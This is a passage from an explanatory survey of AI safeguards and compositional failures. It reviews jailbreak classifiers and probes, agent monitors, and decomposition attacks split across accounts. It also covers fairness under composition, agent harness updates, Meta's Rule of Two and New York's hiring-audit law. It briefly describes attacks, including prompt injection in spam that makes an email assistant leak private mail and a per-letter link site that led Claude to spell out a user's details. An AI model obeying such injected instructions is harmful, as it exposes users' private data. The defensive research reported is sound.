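| Exchange classifiers in two stages | 5 in 569,000 | 0.9 | 28 | 0.036% |
| Two stages, starting with a probe | 1 in 198,000 | 0.5 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

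The exchange classifier had about half the vulnerability rate of the separate checks, but the counts are small. If the two systems were equally strong, chance alone would give the exchange classifier two or fewer of the 15 vulnerabilities about a quarter of the time. The separate checks guarded Claude Sonnet 3.7 and the exchange classifier guarded Claude Opus 4, but Cunningham and colleagues doubt that this difference matters much, because earlier work found that robustness depends mainly on the classifier. The exchange classifier also uses a larger model to read replies than the separate checks did, so some of the improvement may come from the model's size.

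Attackers also took longer to defeat the exchange classifier. Four strategies defeated the separate checks on all eight questions, after an average of 27 hours' work. Only one strategy defeated the exchange classifier on all eight, and it took 100 hours.

Judging every exchange with a large classifier took 50 percent more computation than the separate checks, so the researchers put a smaller classifier in front. The small classifier can raise many false alarms without refusing anybody, because its flags only send exchanges to the large one. It passed on about 10 percent of traffic, and total computation fell by a factor of 5.4. Much of this saving came from efficiency improvements, since the updated large classifier alone would have cut computation by a factor of three.

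In the final version, the first stage is a *probe*, a simple formula applied to numbers that the guarded model already computes as it writes, so it adds almost no computation. The probe sent 5.5 percent of traffic to the large classifier, and the whole system used about a fortieth as much computation as the original exchange classifier. Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* puts the added computation at about 1 percent. The probe and the large classifier also tend to make different mistakes, so averaging their scores caught more attacks than either did alone.

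None of these systems is completely secure. Experts outside the bounty program used automated tools and considerable effort to defeat the two-stage version that lacked the probe.

Probes can monitor agents too. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) trained a probe, a small classifier that tracks a model's internal activity word by word as an agent works. When set to flag at most 5 percent of harmless sessions, it detected 93.1 percent of harmful passages, compared with 72.7 percent for a language model that read the text. It reduced the system's output speed by only 0.6 percent, though it needed an extra processor.

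### Following a conversation

When an attacker spreads a task over many messages, no single exchange contains all the evidence. Pramod and colleagues compared a monitor given only the agent's current message with one given the whole conversation so far. When each was allowed to flag 10 percent of harmless conversations, the single-message monitor caught 78 percent of split tasks and the whole-conversation monitor caught 96 percent.

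That allowance would be very generous on a real service. Suppose 100 conversations in a million are harmful. The better monitor would catch 96 of them and wrongly flag about 100,000 others, so roughly one flag in a thousand would be correct.

The benchmark also measures whether a monitor's first flag is on time, meaning that it comes between the agent's first harmful step and the completion of the task. At its best setting, the whole-conversation monitor first flagged only 17 percent of harmful conversations on time, while the best monitor reached 50 percent. Most of the other first flags were early. An early flag can still prevent the harm, but it interrupts someone over steps that a harmless user might also take. The whole-conversation monitor often flagged the request just before the agent's first harmful step, which is arguably good timing, so its low score is partly due to how the benchmark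 defines "on time".

In most of the tests, the monitors that judged an agent's actions also flagged 28 to 48 percent of the conversations in which the agent refused at the first harmful step. Pramod and colleagues describe a monitor as "a surveillance mechanism over user interactions", and these false alarms would send people's conversations to human reviewers even though the agent had declined to help. One language model wrote all of the agent's messages and tool results in the benchmark, so the rates may differ in real use.

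### Following many accounts

A provider can extend the search from one conversation to everything a user has asked. In their 2025 benchmark, Brown and colleagues kept up to 30 of each user's most suspicious prompts and had a model judge them together. With Llama 3 70B as the judge, the AUC rose from 0.71 to 0.86. A smaller guard model improved only from 0.76 to 0.79, probably because it was worse at reasoning about a long list. False alarms rose sharply for both models when harmful prompts were a small fraction of a user's history. The method also assumes the provider can trace every prompt to the same person.

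Attackers can open several accounts, so investigators sometimes have to connect them afterward. Anthropic uncovered a 2025 espionage campaign against about thirty targets by combining evidence from separate sessions, according to Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*. Their own monitor tries to make such connections while an attack is still under way:

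1. A standard monitor gives each new request a suspicion score.
2. The system converts the request into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then adds it to the most similar group of earlier requests, whichever accounts they came from.
3. If the request is fairly suspicious, or its group has collected enough moderately suspicious ones, a language model reads the most suspicious requests in the group together.
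4. That model allows or refuses the new request.

The system compares each request with a summary of each group, which is much faster than comparing it with every earlier request. About 99 percent of traffic never reaches the third step and suffers little delay. The researchers hid attacks on cybersecurity exercises among ordinary coding and web conversations, with these results:

| Harmless conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Attacks caught | Harmless conversations refused |
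|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Standard | 75% | 2.7% |
| 10 | Cross-account | 81–87% | 2.4–3.1% |
| 100 | Standard | 55% | 1.5% |
| 100 | Cross-account | 66% | 1.5% |

An attack counts as caught if the monitor refuses any of its harmful requests, so the attacker may have finished part of the task by then. The cross-account monitor caught attacks about 30 percent earlier than the standard one. But its advantage shrinks as harmless traffic grows, and a large service probably has far more than 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one.

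Six people then spent two months attacking the monitor with full access to its workings. They found that the monitor could put related requests in different groups, and that ambiguous old requests could remain and cause false alarms. The researchers changed the design in response. They also found that the monitor catches ordinary jailbreaks, because attackers reuse variations of the same prompt across accounts.

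This kind of monitoring affects users' privacy more than a filter that doesn't keep messages. The provider has to store suspicious conversations and have a model analyze them together with other users' conversations. It may also refuse one person's request partly because of what other people asked.

In *TwinGate*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) try to do without user identities. Their system learns to recognize requests that serve the same harmful purpose even when their subjects look unrelated. A second component measures how similar the requests are in ordinary meaning, to avoid mistaking harmless users with a shared interest for conspirators. TwinGate detected more than 76 percent of harmful purposes and wrongly flagged fewer than 0.2 percent of harmless requests.

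### When nobody can see the whole set

Suppose three accounts each request one part of a harmful task. One person may control all three and combine the answers outside the service, or three strangers may have asked for their own reasons. The service receives the same requests from the same accounts at the same times in either case, so it will make the same decisions.

Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, a study with the same lead author as TwinGate, use this argument to work out what any defense can achieve. Suppose the attacker makes one attempt, and harmless requests for the same parts arrive in ways that look just like the attacker's. Then, for the least protected task,

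attack success rate ≥ 1 − *B*/*D*

where *B* is the number of harmless requests the service is willing to block, and *D* is the number it would have to block to stop every attack. If stopping every attack means blocking 1,000 harmless requests, a service that will block only 100 must let at least 90 percent of attacks on that task succeed.

The service can do better if harmless users have long-standing accounts and attackers use new ones. But this advantage depends on the attacker having only one attempt. In a small test under such conditions, one defense stopped every attack on the first attempt but only about 1 percent of attacks when the attacker could retry once.

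The main experiments used 91 tasks and 11,393 harmless requests for the same parts. Defenses were allowed to block at most 1 percent of those requests and 0.5 percent of unrelated ones. Ten defenses either failed to stop the attacks or exceeded these limits. Adapted versions of TwinGate and the cross-account monitor stopped none of the attacks. The earlier tests of those two systems took harmless traffic from general collections of conversations, in which few people would have wanted exactly what the attacker wanted.

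A defense that was given each request's exact contribution to a harmful task, and tallied these contributions across all accounts, stopped every attack but also blocked 22 to 25 percent of the harmless requests for the same parts. A hypothetical defense that was also given the identity of each answer's recipient stopped every attack and blocked no harmless requests. Analyzing the requests more accurately therefore cannot, by itself, stop every attack without blocking harmless requests.

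Sun and colleagues constructed this traffic because public records don't show who combines answers, so their results provide little evidence of how common such attacks are. The problem was less severe when fewer harmless users asked for the same parts. With the fewest such requests, one defense cut the attack success rate to 40 percent on the first attempt while staying within the limits, but the rate rose to 84 percent after five attempts. Monitoring may therefore work better for specialized knowledge with few legitimate users than for everyday programming help.

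Providers could gather evidence about who is asking, through verified identities, payment records or costs for opening new accounts. They could also restrict what an agent can do, for example by giving it only the tools a particular user has permission to use. Sun and colleagues note that these measures reduce access and privacy. An identity check might exclude people who lack documents or have a good reason to stay anonymous.

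Even a provider that knows every customer sees only the requests sent to its own models. Two companies could compare records, but that would expose private conversations to more people. Comparing records also wouldn't catch the combination of Claude and Llama that Jones and colleagues tested if the attacker ran Llama on a private computer.

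## Systems built from parts that each passed

Parts that work well alone can also fail together when nobody is attacking them. Suppose a recruiter and a household goods shop both want a website's only ad space. *Fairness Under Composition* (Dwork and Ilvento, 2018) shows that each advertiser can choose its audience fairly while the website still shows the job ad unfairly.

### Two fair advertisers, one space

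Their main standard is individual fairness, which requires similar people to have similar chances of selection. For each task, a number between 0 and 1 measures how much two people differ in ways that matter to that task. The two people's chances may differ by at most that number.

Suppose Ann and Ben are equally qualified for the job. The recruiter must treat them alike, so it bids for each of them half the time. Ann is much more likely to buy household goods, and the difference between her and Ben for that task is 0.6. The shop bids for Ann 80 percent of the time and for Ben 20 percent. Both advertisers meet the standard. When both bid for the same person, the shop wins because it pays more. If the bids are independent, then

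chance of seeing the job ad = (1 − shop's bidding rate) × recruiter's bidding rate

This is 0.2 × 0.5 = 10 percent for Ann and 0.8 × 0.5 = 40 percent for Ben. The website produces a gap of 30 percentage points between them, and the standard allows none.

Tossing a coin when both advertisers bid would narrow the gap without closing it, since Ann would see the job ad 30 percent of the time and Ben 45 percent. Dwork and Ilvento prove that under any rule for settling such ties, some pair of fair classifiers becomes unfair when they compete, except in trivial cases where any two people count as either identical or completely different. Not every pair fails. The job ads would stay fair if the shop bid equally often for everyone.

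To measure the possible effect, the researchers simulated 100 students who could be invited to a seminar or a free pizza lunch at the same hour, but not both. When the seminar chose first, 23 percent of all pairs of students had a larger gap in their chances of getting pizza than the standard allowed. In an average run, the worst gap exceeded the limit by 35 points. When a coin toss settled ties, the worst violations were roughly half as large but occurred for both events. Dwork and Ilvento also cite a field study by Lambrecht and Tucker, in which competition for certain groups' attention skewed the delivery of a job ad intended to be gender-neutral.

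The website can avoid the problem by choosing an advertiser at random before it looks at the person, then running only that advertiser's classifier. Ann and Ben would each see the job ad 25 percent of the time. But the space stays empty whenever the chosen advertiser doesn't want the person, even if the other one does. In the simulation, this method lost about half the value of the invitations. Raising every student's chance by 10 percent reduced the loss to about 40 percent.

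### Repairs, chains and queues

A repair based on group averages can hide the unfairness. Suppose half the women in the audience are new mothers, and the shop always outbids the recruiter for them. The recruiter bids for half of all men and half of all women, so its ad reaches 50 percent of men but only 25 percent of women. To close the gap, the recruiter bids for every woman. The ad then reaches 50 percent of women and passes the gender check, but new mothers still never see it.

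A subgroup audit could find this only if the recruiter's data recorded who is a parent. Dwork and Ilvento point out that employers often lack this information and may be forbidden to collect it, while a shop can legitimately use it. Testing one component can also mislead in the opposite direction. Dwork and Ilvento show that a classifier can look unfair alone and still be the right choice for a fair system. For example, a recruiter that bids extra for new mothers might only be offsetting the shop's bids.

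Several fair decisions about the same goal can also add up to an unfair result. Suppose two students' qualifications differ by 10 points, and fairness requires that their chances of admission differ by no more than that. Every college admits one with a 20 percent chance and the other with a 30 percent chance. If both apply to the same two colleges, their chances of at least one offer are 36 and 51 percent, a gap of 15 points. With ten colleges, the chances are 89 and 97 percent, and the gap of 8 points is within the limit again. Dwork and Ilvento prove that the gap never exceeds the limit if every college gives every student at least a 50 percent chance.

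That protection disappears when a person has to pass every stage. If one person has a 90 percent chance of passing each of two stages and another has a 50 percent chance, their chances of passing both are 81 and 25 percent, so the gap grows from 40 points to 56. The order of cases also matters. A bank might sort loan applicants into risk bands fairly, but if its software lists them by surname and the money is limited, an applicant named Adams is more likely to get a loan than one named Zhang.

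### Capabilities that need each other

*Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) gives a condition under which two agents can together do something forbidden that neither can do alone. Its model consists of a set of capabilities and rules about which ones lead to others.

Suppose every rule requires only one capability to gain another. For instance, access to someone's calendar reveals their travel dates, and the travel dates reveal when their home is empty. Anything two agents can reach together is then at the end of a chain that starts from one capability, and the agent that has that capability could follow the chain alone. The pair can therefore reach exactly the union of what each agent can reach alone, so if neither agent can reach anything forbidden, the pair can't either.

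This argument fails if some rule has two requirements. Take three capabilities:

- reading customer records
- sending email outside the company
- leaking customer records, which requires both of the others

An agent that can only read records cannot leak them, and neither can an agent that can only send email. If the first can pass data to the second, they can leak the records together. Spera proves that sets of capabilities can be safe separately but unsafe when combined. This is the smallest possible example because it involves only two harmless capabilities and the forbidden one they produce together.

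This small example is enough to show that no inspection limited to separate agents can guarantee the safety of every system built from them. But it doesn't show how many real systems contain such a rule, or how often the rule leads to harm. The model also treats a capability as either present or absent, so it describes what agents could do, not how likely they are to do it. Spera acknowledges that the phenomenon is old. Security researchers have studied for decades how people combine harmless privileges into dangerous ones.

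Spera examined 900 records of multi-tool tasks from two public benchmarks to find out how common joint requirements are. In 42.6 percent of the records, at least one step needed several earlier steps at once. The tasks were ordinary ones, not safety incidents. A program inferred the requirements for one of the benchmarks. The theorem's condition thus appears to be common, but the figure does not measure how often it produces danger.

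Checking a known team of agents is easy if the rules for how their capabilities combine are also known. An inspector can pool the agents' capabilities and apply the rules until no new capability appears, which takes time roughly proportional to the length of the rule list. Writing the list is hard because nobody can name everything that an agent able to write and run its own programs might do with one more tool.

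A stricter test of each agent would not fully solve the problem either. Franco and Gershenson (2026), in *Pandora's Toolbox or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, imagine agents that send a number and agents that run a dangerous program if they receive a particular number. Each agent is safe alone. An agent that sends 1 is also safe with one that reacts to 2, so a test that allows every safe pair must approve both. It must likewise approve an agent that sends 2 and one that reacts to 1. But then the agent that sends 1 and the agent that reacts to 1 have both been approved, and together they run the program. Rejecting every agent that reacts to any number would prevent this, but it would also exclude safe pairs.

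### Updates that are safe alone

Some agents now update themselves between tasks. The model stays the same, but the software around it, called the *harness*, changes as the agent stores memories, revises its prompts, and acquires skills and tools. Developers can test each update before accepting it. *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when two or three accepted updates are active at once.

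Their example is an agent whose rules let authorized people use the bank accounts in its memory. One update adds Bob to the authorized group in its prompt, and another adds a bank account to its memory.

| | Account not in memory | Account in memory |
|---|---|---|
| Bob not authorized | Safe | Safe, because Bob has no access |
| Bob authorized | Safe, because there is no account to use | Bob can use the account |

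In all the experiments, the researchers ran the agent on each task with neither update, with each one alone, and with both. They counted a pair as eligible only if the original agent was safe and each update alone was safe and still let the agent do its job. A failure was a safety violation that appeared only with both updates, and they inspected the agent's actions to confirm that the combination had caused it. For three updates, they ran all eight combinations and counted a triple as eligible only if every smaller set passed.

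The agent ran on Qwen3-32B, an open model. Existing methods for self-improving agents generated the updates, and no attacker was involved. The three benchmarks gave these results:

| | AgentDojo | Agent-SafetyBench | Agent Security Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs tested | 600 | 182 | 1,362 |
| Eligible pairs | 157 | 11 | 1,243 |
| Pairs that failed together | 22 (14.0%) | 2 (18.2%) | 19 (1.5%) |
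| Eligible triples | 138 | 9, too few to analyze | 578 |
| Triples that failed together | 15 (10.9%) | Not tested | 3 (0.5%) |

Testing every pair would have missed all 18 failures among the triples. Some failures in conventional software also occur only when three or more factors combine.

The study is good evidence that such failures arise without an attacker, but weak evidence of how often they do. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the percentages don't estimate how often deployed agents fail. All the AgentDojo cases are variations on one request, to calculate a refund, and use the same tool update with one of ten others, so the 22 failures may reflect only a few underlying conflicts. The 18.2 percent comes from 11 pairs. The 1.5 percent from Agent Security Bench rests on much broader evidence, since that benchmark covers ten kinds of agent, from finance to aerospace. It gives each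 a consequential tool that its tasks don't call for, such as one that shuts down a system. The counts also don't separate failures that recur from those that happened once.

### Checking only the combinations in use

With ten versions each of the memory, the prompts and the tools, there are 300 pairs and 1,000 triples from different components, and each new version adds another 120 combinations. Zhang and colleagues therefore built a monitor that tries to check only the combinations that matter:

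1. It keeps a map of all the versions, with links between groups of two or more that have acted together or plausibly could.
2. When an update arrives, it looks at the nearby part of the map and proposes new links. A small language model discards the implausible ones.
3. While the agent works, the monitor tracks which versions affect the current decision. If every member of a linked group is active, it checks the agent's next action and blocks it if it is unsafe.

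The researchers compared it with a simpler monitor that checks every action:

| | AgentDojo | Agent-SafetyBench | Agent Security Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures without a monitor | 22 | 2 | 19 |
| Failures left, checking every action | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Failures left, checking linked groups | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Share of actions checked, linked groups | 33.6% | 20.1% | 24.6% |
| Added seconds per task, every action | 103.9 | 139.5 | 80.5 |
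| Added seconds per task, linked groups | 32.5 | 28.1 | 19.8 |

The selective monitor stopped 40 of the 43 failures while checking between a fifth and a third of the actions. An existing method that retests the whole agent after every update left 12 failures. A test run reveals a conflict between two updates only if the task uses both, so conflicting updates may cause no failures until a later request needs both.

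These results show that the monitor is good at deciding when to check. They are weaker evidence that it would recognize harm in a real deployment, because its safety checker used the same criterion that the researchers used to count failures. A company would have to write its own criterion, for situations it may not have foreseen. The monitor's effect on usefulness is also unclear, because the study reports no completion rate for the agent without any safeguard. With the monitor, the agent completed its task in 55 to 63 percent of eligible cases, a rate similar to or higher than when every action was checked.

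### Privacy losses that add up

Some guarantees survive composition because they were designed to. The best-known example is differential privacy. A release of statistics has privacy loss ε if adding or removing one person's record changes the probability of any result by a factor of at most *e*<sup>ε</sup>.

Suppose an agency makes two releases, with losses ε₁ and ε₂. The probability of any particular pair of results then changes by a factor of at most

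*e*<sup>ε₁</sup> × *e*<sup>ε₂</sup> = *e*<sup>ε₁ + ε₂</sup>

so the losses add. Ten releases with a loss of 0.1 each have a total loss of at most 1, even if someone chooses each question after seeing the earlier answers. The agency can set a total budget and check each release separately, because it knows how the separate figures combine.

Fairness has no such rule. Dwork and Ilvento explain that privacy loss accumulates in a single quantity, while unfairness can rise or fall as decisions combine, and each task has its own limit. The shop was allowed to treat Ann and Ben very differently, and because of the competition, that difference also affected the job ads, where no difference was allowed.

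Differential privacy makes published statistics less accurate. A standard way to protect a count is to add random noise with an average size of 1/ε, where ε is the privacy budget used on that count. An agency with a budget of 1 could publish one count that is typically off by about 1 person, or ten counts that are each off by about 10. Once it has used up its budget, it must refuse further questions or accept a weaker guarantee. The total privacy loss also grows when other organizations publish statistics about the same people, and there may be no agency that knows how much they have all released.

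### Contracts between components

Engineers can also write an *assume-guarantee contract* for each component, specifying its assumptions about the other components and what it guarantees if those assumptions hold. If the other components' guarantees satisfy each component's assumptions, engineers can combine the separate proofs into a proof about the whole system. For the heater and the hair dryer, the contracts would list the current each appliance draws and the spare capacity it needs, so the mismatch would be visible before anyone plugged them in.

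*End-to-end Compositional Verification of Program Safety through Verified and Verifying Compilation* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applies this kind of reasoning to a program written in two languages. One part, in C, keeps data in ten slots numbered 0 to 9. The other part, in a small language modeled on Rust, chooses a slot by dividing a number by the count of slots and taking the remainder. Its specification requires a nonzero count and guarantees a result smaller than the count. The C part always supplies ten, which meets the requirement, and depends on the guarantee to avoid reading past the last slot. Each part is safe only with a partner that meets its conditions. Wu and colleagues verify each part under those conditions, then prove that the combined machine-level program is safe.

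The drawback is that someone has to state every condition precisely and prove that each part meets its own conditions. The result also covers only the errors named in the proof. For example, the compiler for the Rust-like language prevents programs from using memory after releasing it, but not from dividing by zero, so the researchers had to deal with other errors separately.

Contracts are harder to apply to language models. A developer can write the assumption "incoming documents contain no hidden instructions", but generally can't prove it, or prove what the model will do if the assumption is false. Contracts work better for the conventional software around the model, such as the code that decides which tools it may call. Even there, a contract protects only against outcomes that someone thought to include. Spera notes that two components can both satisfy their contracts and still produce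 a dangerous capability together. To prevent Bob's access to the account, the contract for the prompt would have to mention what the memory may contain.

### Rules that forbid combinations

A developer who can't prove that a combination is safe can rule it out. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) says that, within one session, an agent should have no more than two of these three properties:

- It processes input from untrusted sources.
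- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change things or communicate with the outside world.

If an email assistant has all three properties, an attacker can use prompt injection in a spam message to make it collect the user's private mail and send it back. Removing any one property prevents this attack. The assistant could read mail only from trusted senders, work without private data, or write only to trusted recipients unless a person approves the draft.

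This is simpler than testing combinations, because the developer only needs to know which properties an agent has. But the rule also blocks harmless and useful work, since an assistant that ignores strangers can't answer a new customer. OpenAI accepted a similar trade-off in June 2026 with Lockdown Mode, an optional ChatGPT setting that limits outgoing network requests. The programmer Simon Willison, who had earlier named the same three properties the "lethal trifecta", welcomed the setting. He quotes OpenAI's security chief as saying that it reduces functionality somewhat and is meant for people at elevated risk.

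If a task needs all three properties, Meta requires supervision, for instance by a person who approves the agent's actions. Human approval may be a weak safeguard. Meta cautions that users may confirm a warning without reading it. According to Willison, Anthropic slipped one clearly dangerous command into the work of 1,053 paid testers, and only 13.6 percent refused it. Anthropic's automatic approval system would have blocked 89 percent of those commands.

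Meta presents the rule as necessary only until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection. In a 2026 evaluation that Anthropic commissioned, all 720 injection attempts failed against three Claude models that used the automatic system. Willison wants more independent confirmation and still prefers to keep agents away from data and tools that could cause harm, a restriction that works even against attacks no tester has tried.

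Restrictions of this kind can themselves fail when permitted actions are combined. Willison describes a defense meant to stop Claude from putting private information into web addresses. Claude could open only addresses that came from the user, a search or a page it had already opened. A researcher, Ayush Paul, built a site with a link for each letter and instructions to spell out the user's name by following the links. Every address was permitted, but the sequence revealed the user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic fixed this by no longer letting Claude follow links from pages it had opened.

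The Rule of Two has a similar weakness if developers apply it to each agent separately. Suppose one agent browses the web without access to private data and saves its notes in a company folder. A second agent reads only company files, but can use private data and send email. Each has two of the three properties, but if the notes contain an attacker's instructions, the pair has all three. Meta suggests filtering an agent's data by author, which would help here only if the folder records that the notes came from the web, not just that a colleague's agent wrote them.

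## What wider coverage costs

A developer who can't prove a combination safe or forbid it has to test it. If prompts vary along six attributes with four values each, a few dozen prompts are enough to include every pair of values, but measuring how often each pair fails takes thousands. The effort depends mainly on whether the tester can make up the cases or has to find them in real data.

### A budget for six attributes

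Suppose a tester wants to know a chatbot's failure rate in each cell to within 5 percentage points, at 95 percent confidence. If a run means one prompt, one answer and one grade, the margin of error after *n* runs is at most

1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / *n*)

which falls to 0.05 at about 385 runs.

Six attributes with four values each have 24 single values, 240 pairs, 1,280 triples and 4,096 full combinations. At 385 runs per pair, testing the pairs one by one would take 240 × 385 = 92,400 runs. But every prompt has a value for all six attributes, so each run counts toward 15 pairs. Any two attributes have 16 combinations of values, and a perfectly balanced design gives each combination a sixteenth of the runs. Testing all 240 pairs therefore takes at least 16 × 385 = 6,160 runs.

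Suppose the chatbot's developer charges $5 per million tokens (word fragments) read and $25 per million written. A 400-token prompt with a 320-token answer then costs one cent. Suppose also that grading an answer costs another cent if a second model does it and $1 if a person does.

| Coverage | Cells | Minimum runs | Cost if a model grades | Cost if people grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single values | 24 | 1,540 | $31 | $1,555 |
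| Pairs | 240 | 6,160 | $123 | $6,222 |
| Triples | 1,280 | 24,640 | $493 | $24,886 |
| Full combinations | 4,096 | 1,576,960 | $31,539 | $1.59 million |

At these prices, testing pairs costs only $92 more than testing single values when a model is the grader, so cost is a poor reason to stop at single values. The minimum for pairs stays at 6,160 runs even if the tester adds four more attributes, because each run then covers 45 pairs. Testing every combination of all ten attributes would take about 404 million runs and cost about $8 million.

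The tester should spread the runs over many full combinations. A balanced design can use as few as 32, but each pair would then appear with only two settings of the other four attributes, which could distort the pair's rate. The pair budget is large enough to try all 4,096 combinations at least once.

Rare failures take more runs to rule out. A tester who sees no failures in 385 runs can conclude, with 95 percent confidence, that the failure rate is below about 0.8 percent. That may be good enough for rude answers but not for instructions for making a weapon. Lowering the limit to 0.01 percent takes about 30,000 runs per cell, or 480,000 for all the pairs, which costs about $9,600. But more runs can't correct a grader's mistakes. If the grader wrongly fails 3 percent of good answers, a perfect chatbot will appear to fail 3 percent of the time in every cell.

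### When the cases are people

An auditor checking how a hiring tool has treated real applicants can't invent more of them. To find 385 people in a cell that holds 10 percent of the population, the auditor needs about 3,850 records. A cell that holds 1 percent requires about 38,500, and one that holds 0.01 percent requires about 3.85 million.

The auditor could look for members of the rare group instead, but would need to know in advance who belongs to it. The people who agree to take part may also differ from ordinary applicants. Rahul and colleagues avoided these problems by inventing 10,000 people. They used quotas to make the values of each of five attributes equally common, and gave each person a religion in which their caste occurs. Even so, the largest cell they tested was more than twenty times the size of the smallest.

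### Why weighting by size is cheap

Subgroup fairness, which multiplies each group's gap by its share of the population, needs far less data. Every record helps to estimate, for example, the share of all applicants who belong to a certain group and were rejected, because an applicant outside the group counts as a zero. The number of records needed therefore doesn't depend on the group's size.

It hardly depends on the number of groups either. The chance of a large error shrinks exponentially as the sample grows, so a few more records make each estimate reliable enough for the auditor to rely on many of them at once. A standard result, Hoeffding's inequality, gives a sufficient sample for *m* groups, with every share within 5 points at 95 percent confidence overall:

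*n* = ln(2*m* / 0.05) / (2 × 0.05²)

The required sample is about 1,370 records for 24 groups, 1,830 for 240, 2,400 for 4,096 and 3,500 for a million. Kearns and colleagues make the same point about yes-or-no attributes, where each new attribute doubles the number of groups but adds only a fixed amount to the required sample. Searching through all those groups can still be computationally hard. If an auditor wants the guarantee to cover any model that training might produce, rather than one finished model, the sample must also grow with the models' complexity.

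The weighted guarantee needs less data because it is weaker, leaving very small groups unprotected. To estimate such a group's rejection rate to within 5 percentage points, the auditor still needs 385 of its members. The total sample needed for an unweighted guarantee therefore grows in inverse proportion to the population share of the smallest group it covers.

Molina and Loiseau give two reasons for leaving out the rarest groups. A company might find it very limiting to guarantee fairness for kinds of clients it almost never has, and it might be able to directly compensate the few people it treats badly. They add that the assessment should change if the mix of clients does. But a company can compensate people only if it knows whom it treated badly, and an audit that gives tiny groups almost no weight is unlikely to reveal that.

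### The price of many tests

Suppose the chatbot has no real differences between cells, and the tester checks all 240 pairs at the usual 5 percent significance level. About 0.05 × 240 = 12 pairs will look abnormal by chance. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5 percent among the tests. Each pair must then differ from the expected rate by about 3.71 standard errors instead of 1.96. To keep the margin at 5 points, the sample has to grow by a factor of

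(3.71 / 1.96)² ≈ 3.6

The pair budget rises from 6,160 runs to about 22,000, or from $123 to $440. If the tester wants an 80 percent chance of detecting a gap of a given size, the budget grows by a factor of about 2.6 instead. Testing all 4,096 full combinations would produce about 205 false alarms without a correction, and correcting for them multiplies the sample by about five. As with weighted guarantees, this multiplier depends only on the logarithm of the number of tests.

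A correction for multiple tests works only if the tester has estimated the random variation properly. Rahul and colleagues ran a separate regression for each question in their questionnaires, with a Bonferroni correction, on artificial data that contained no interactions. When they used the usual formula, which assumes equal random variation in every cell, the regressions produced at least one false positive in every dataset. Using a formula that allows the variation to differ between cells reduced this to 3.3 percent of datasets.

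### New York's race-by-sex ratios

New York City requires some employers to check combinations. Local Law 144 bars them from using certain automated hiring or promotion tools unless an independent auditor has tested the tool for bias within the past year. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) sets the method. The auditor divides each group's selection rate by the highest rate of any group to get an *impact ratio*, and does this separately for sex, for race and ethnicity, and for combinations of the two.

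The rule includes an invented example with 2,571 applicants. The ratio for women is 0.979 and the lowest ratio for any race is 0.84, so the tool satisfies the 80 percent rule when sex and race are checked separately. Among the 14 combinations of sex and race, only Native American women fall below 0.8. The tool selected 7 of the 17, a ratio of 0.789, and selecting one more would have raised the ratio to 0.90. To measure these women's selection rate to within 5 percentage points, the auditor would need about 58,000 applicants with the same mix of groups.

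The rule lets the auditor omit the impact ratio of any group that makes up less than 2 percent of the data. Three of the 14 combinations in the example are that small, including Native American women. The auditor must still explain the omission and publish the group's size and selection rate, so a reader could calculate the ratio.

A limit based on a minimum number of people would make more sense than one based on a share of the data. Two percent of 2,571 applicants is 51 people, and a selection rate measured on so few could be off by 14 points. Two percent of a million applicants is 20,000 people, enough to measure the rate to within 0.7 points, yet an auditor could omit the ratio for any group smaller than that.

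Small groups that remain in the audit can distort everyone else's ratio. In the rule's second example, with 168 applicants, one of the two groups with the highest selection rate consists of four Pacific Islander men. Suppose a tool's underlying selection rate is 50 percent for every group, and the auditor has data on 25 people in each of 14 groups. By chance, the highest observed rate will typically be about 67 percent and the lowest about 33 percent, a ratio of about 0.5. With 385 people in each group, the typical ratio is about 0.84.

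Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, studied the 116 audits they could find from the law's first 16 months. In 53 percent of them, at least one ratio was below 0.8. All the low ratios came from comparisons by race or by race and sex together, none from sex alone. The 2 percent exception frequently removed the ratios for Native Americans and Pacific Islanders.

Some audits provide little evidence of how a tool treats anyone. The rule allows invented data when there are too few real cases, and Gerchick and colleagues found audits in which the applicants' scores came from a random number generator. Employers can also rely on data pooled from several companies, even if those companies use different cutoffs. The law requires only that an audit take place and that employers publish a summary, not that the tool achieve any particular ratio.

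### Enforcement so far

Enforcement began on July 5, 2023, according to DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*. Two years later, then-commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga told a city council committee that the agency had received few complaints, was not an expert in AI or discrimination, and had received no new resources for this law. Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action when they published in 2025.

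In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public agencies, called enforcement of New York City's AI hiring law "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarizes the findings. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, but the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. Three quarters of the Comptroller's test calls to the city's hotline never reached DCWP. The department agreed to most of the recommendations. It can impose penalties of up to $1,500 per violation per day.

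Enforcement may now become stricter. The law firm WilmerHale reports in *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) that DCWP has a new commissioner, a larger budget and staff, and a division for data analysis, and that algorithmic decisions are among its priorities. In *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026), Cunningham and Witt warn employers not to mistake quiet enforcement for low risk, since structured reviews can reveal violations that complaints don't.

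Cunningham and Witt describe a Connecticut law, effective in October 2027, that borrows from New York's Local Law 144 but requires notices to applicants and employees instead of audits. Employers there can still benefit from testing, because courts may consider evidence of it in discrimination cases.

### Asking people who they are

An auditor can place people in cells only if their attributes are on record. Suppose applicants are asked six questions about themselves, and 10 percent skip each question, independently of the others. The auditor can place 81 percent of applicants in the cells for any pair of attributes, but only 53 percent in the cells for all six. A larger sample makes up for the lost numbers, but it doesn't correct the bias if people who skip questions fare differently from those who answer.

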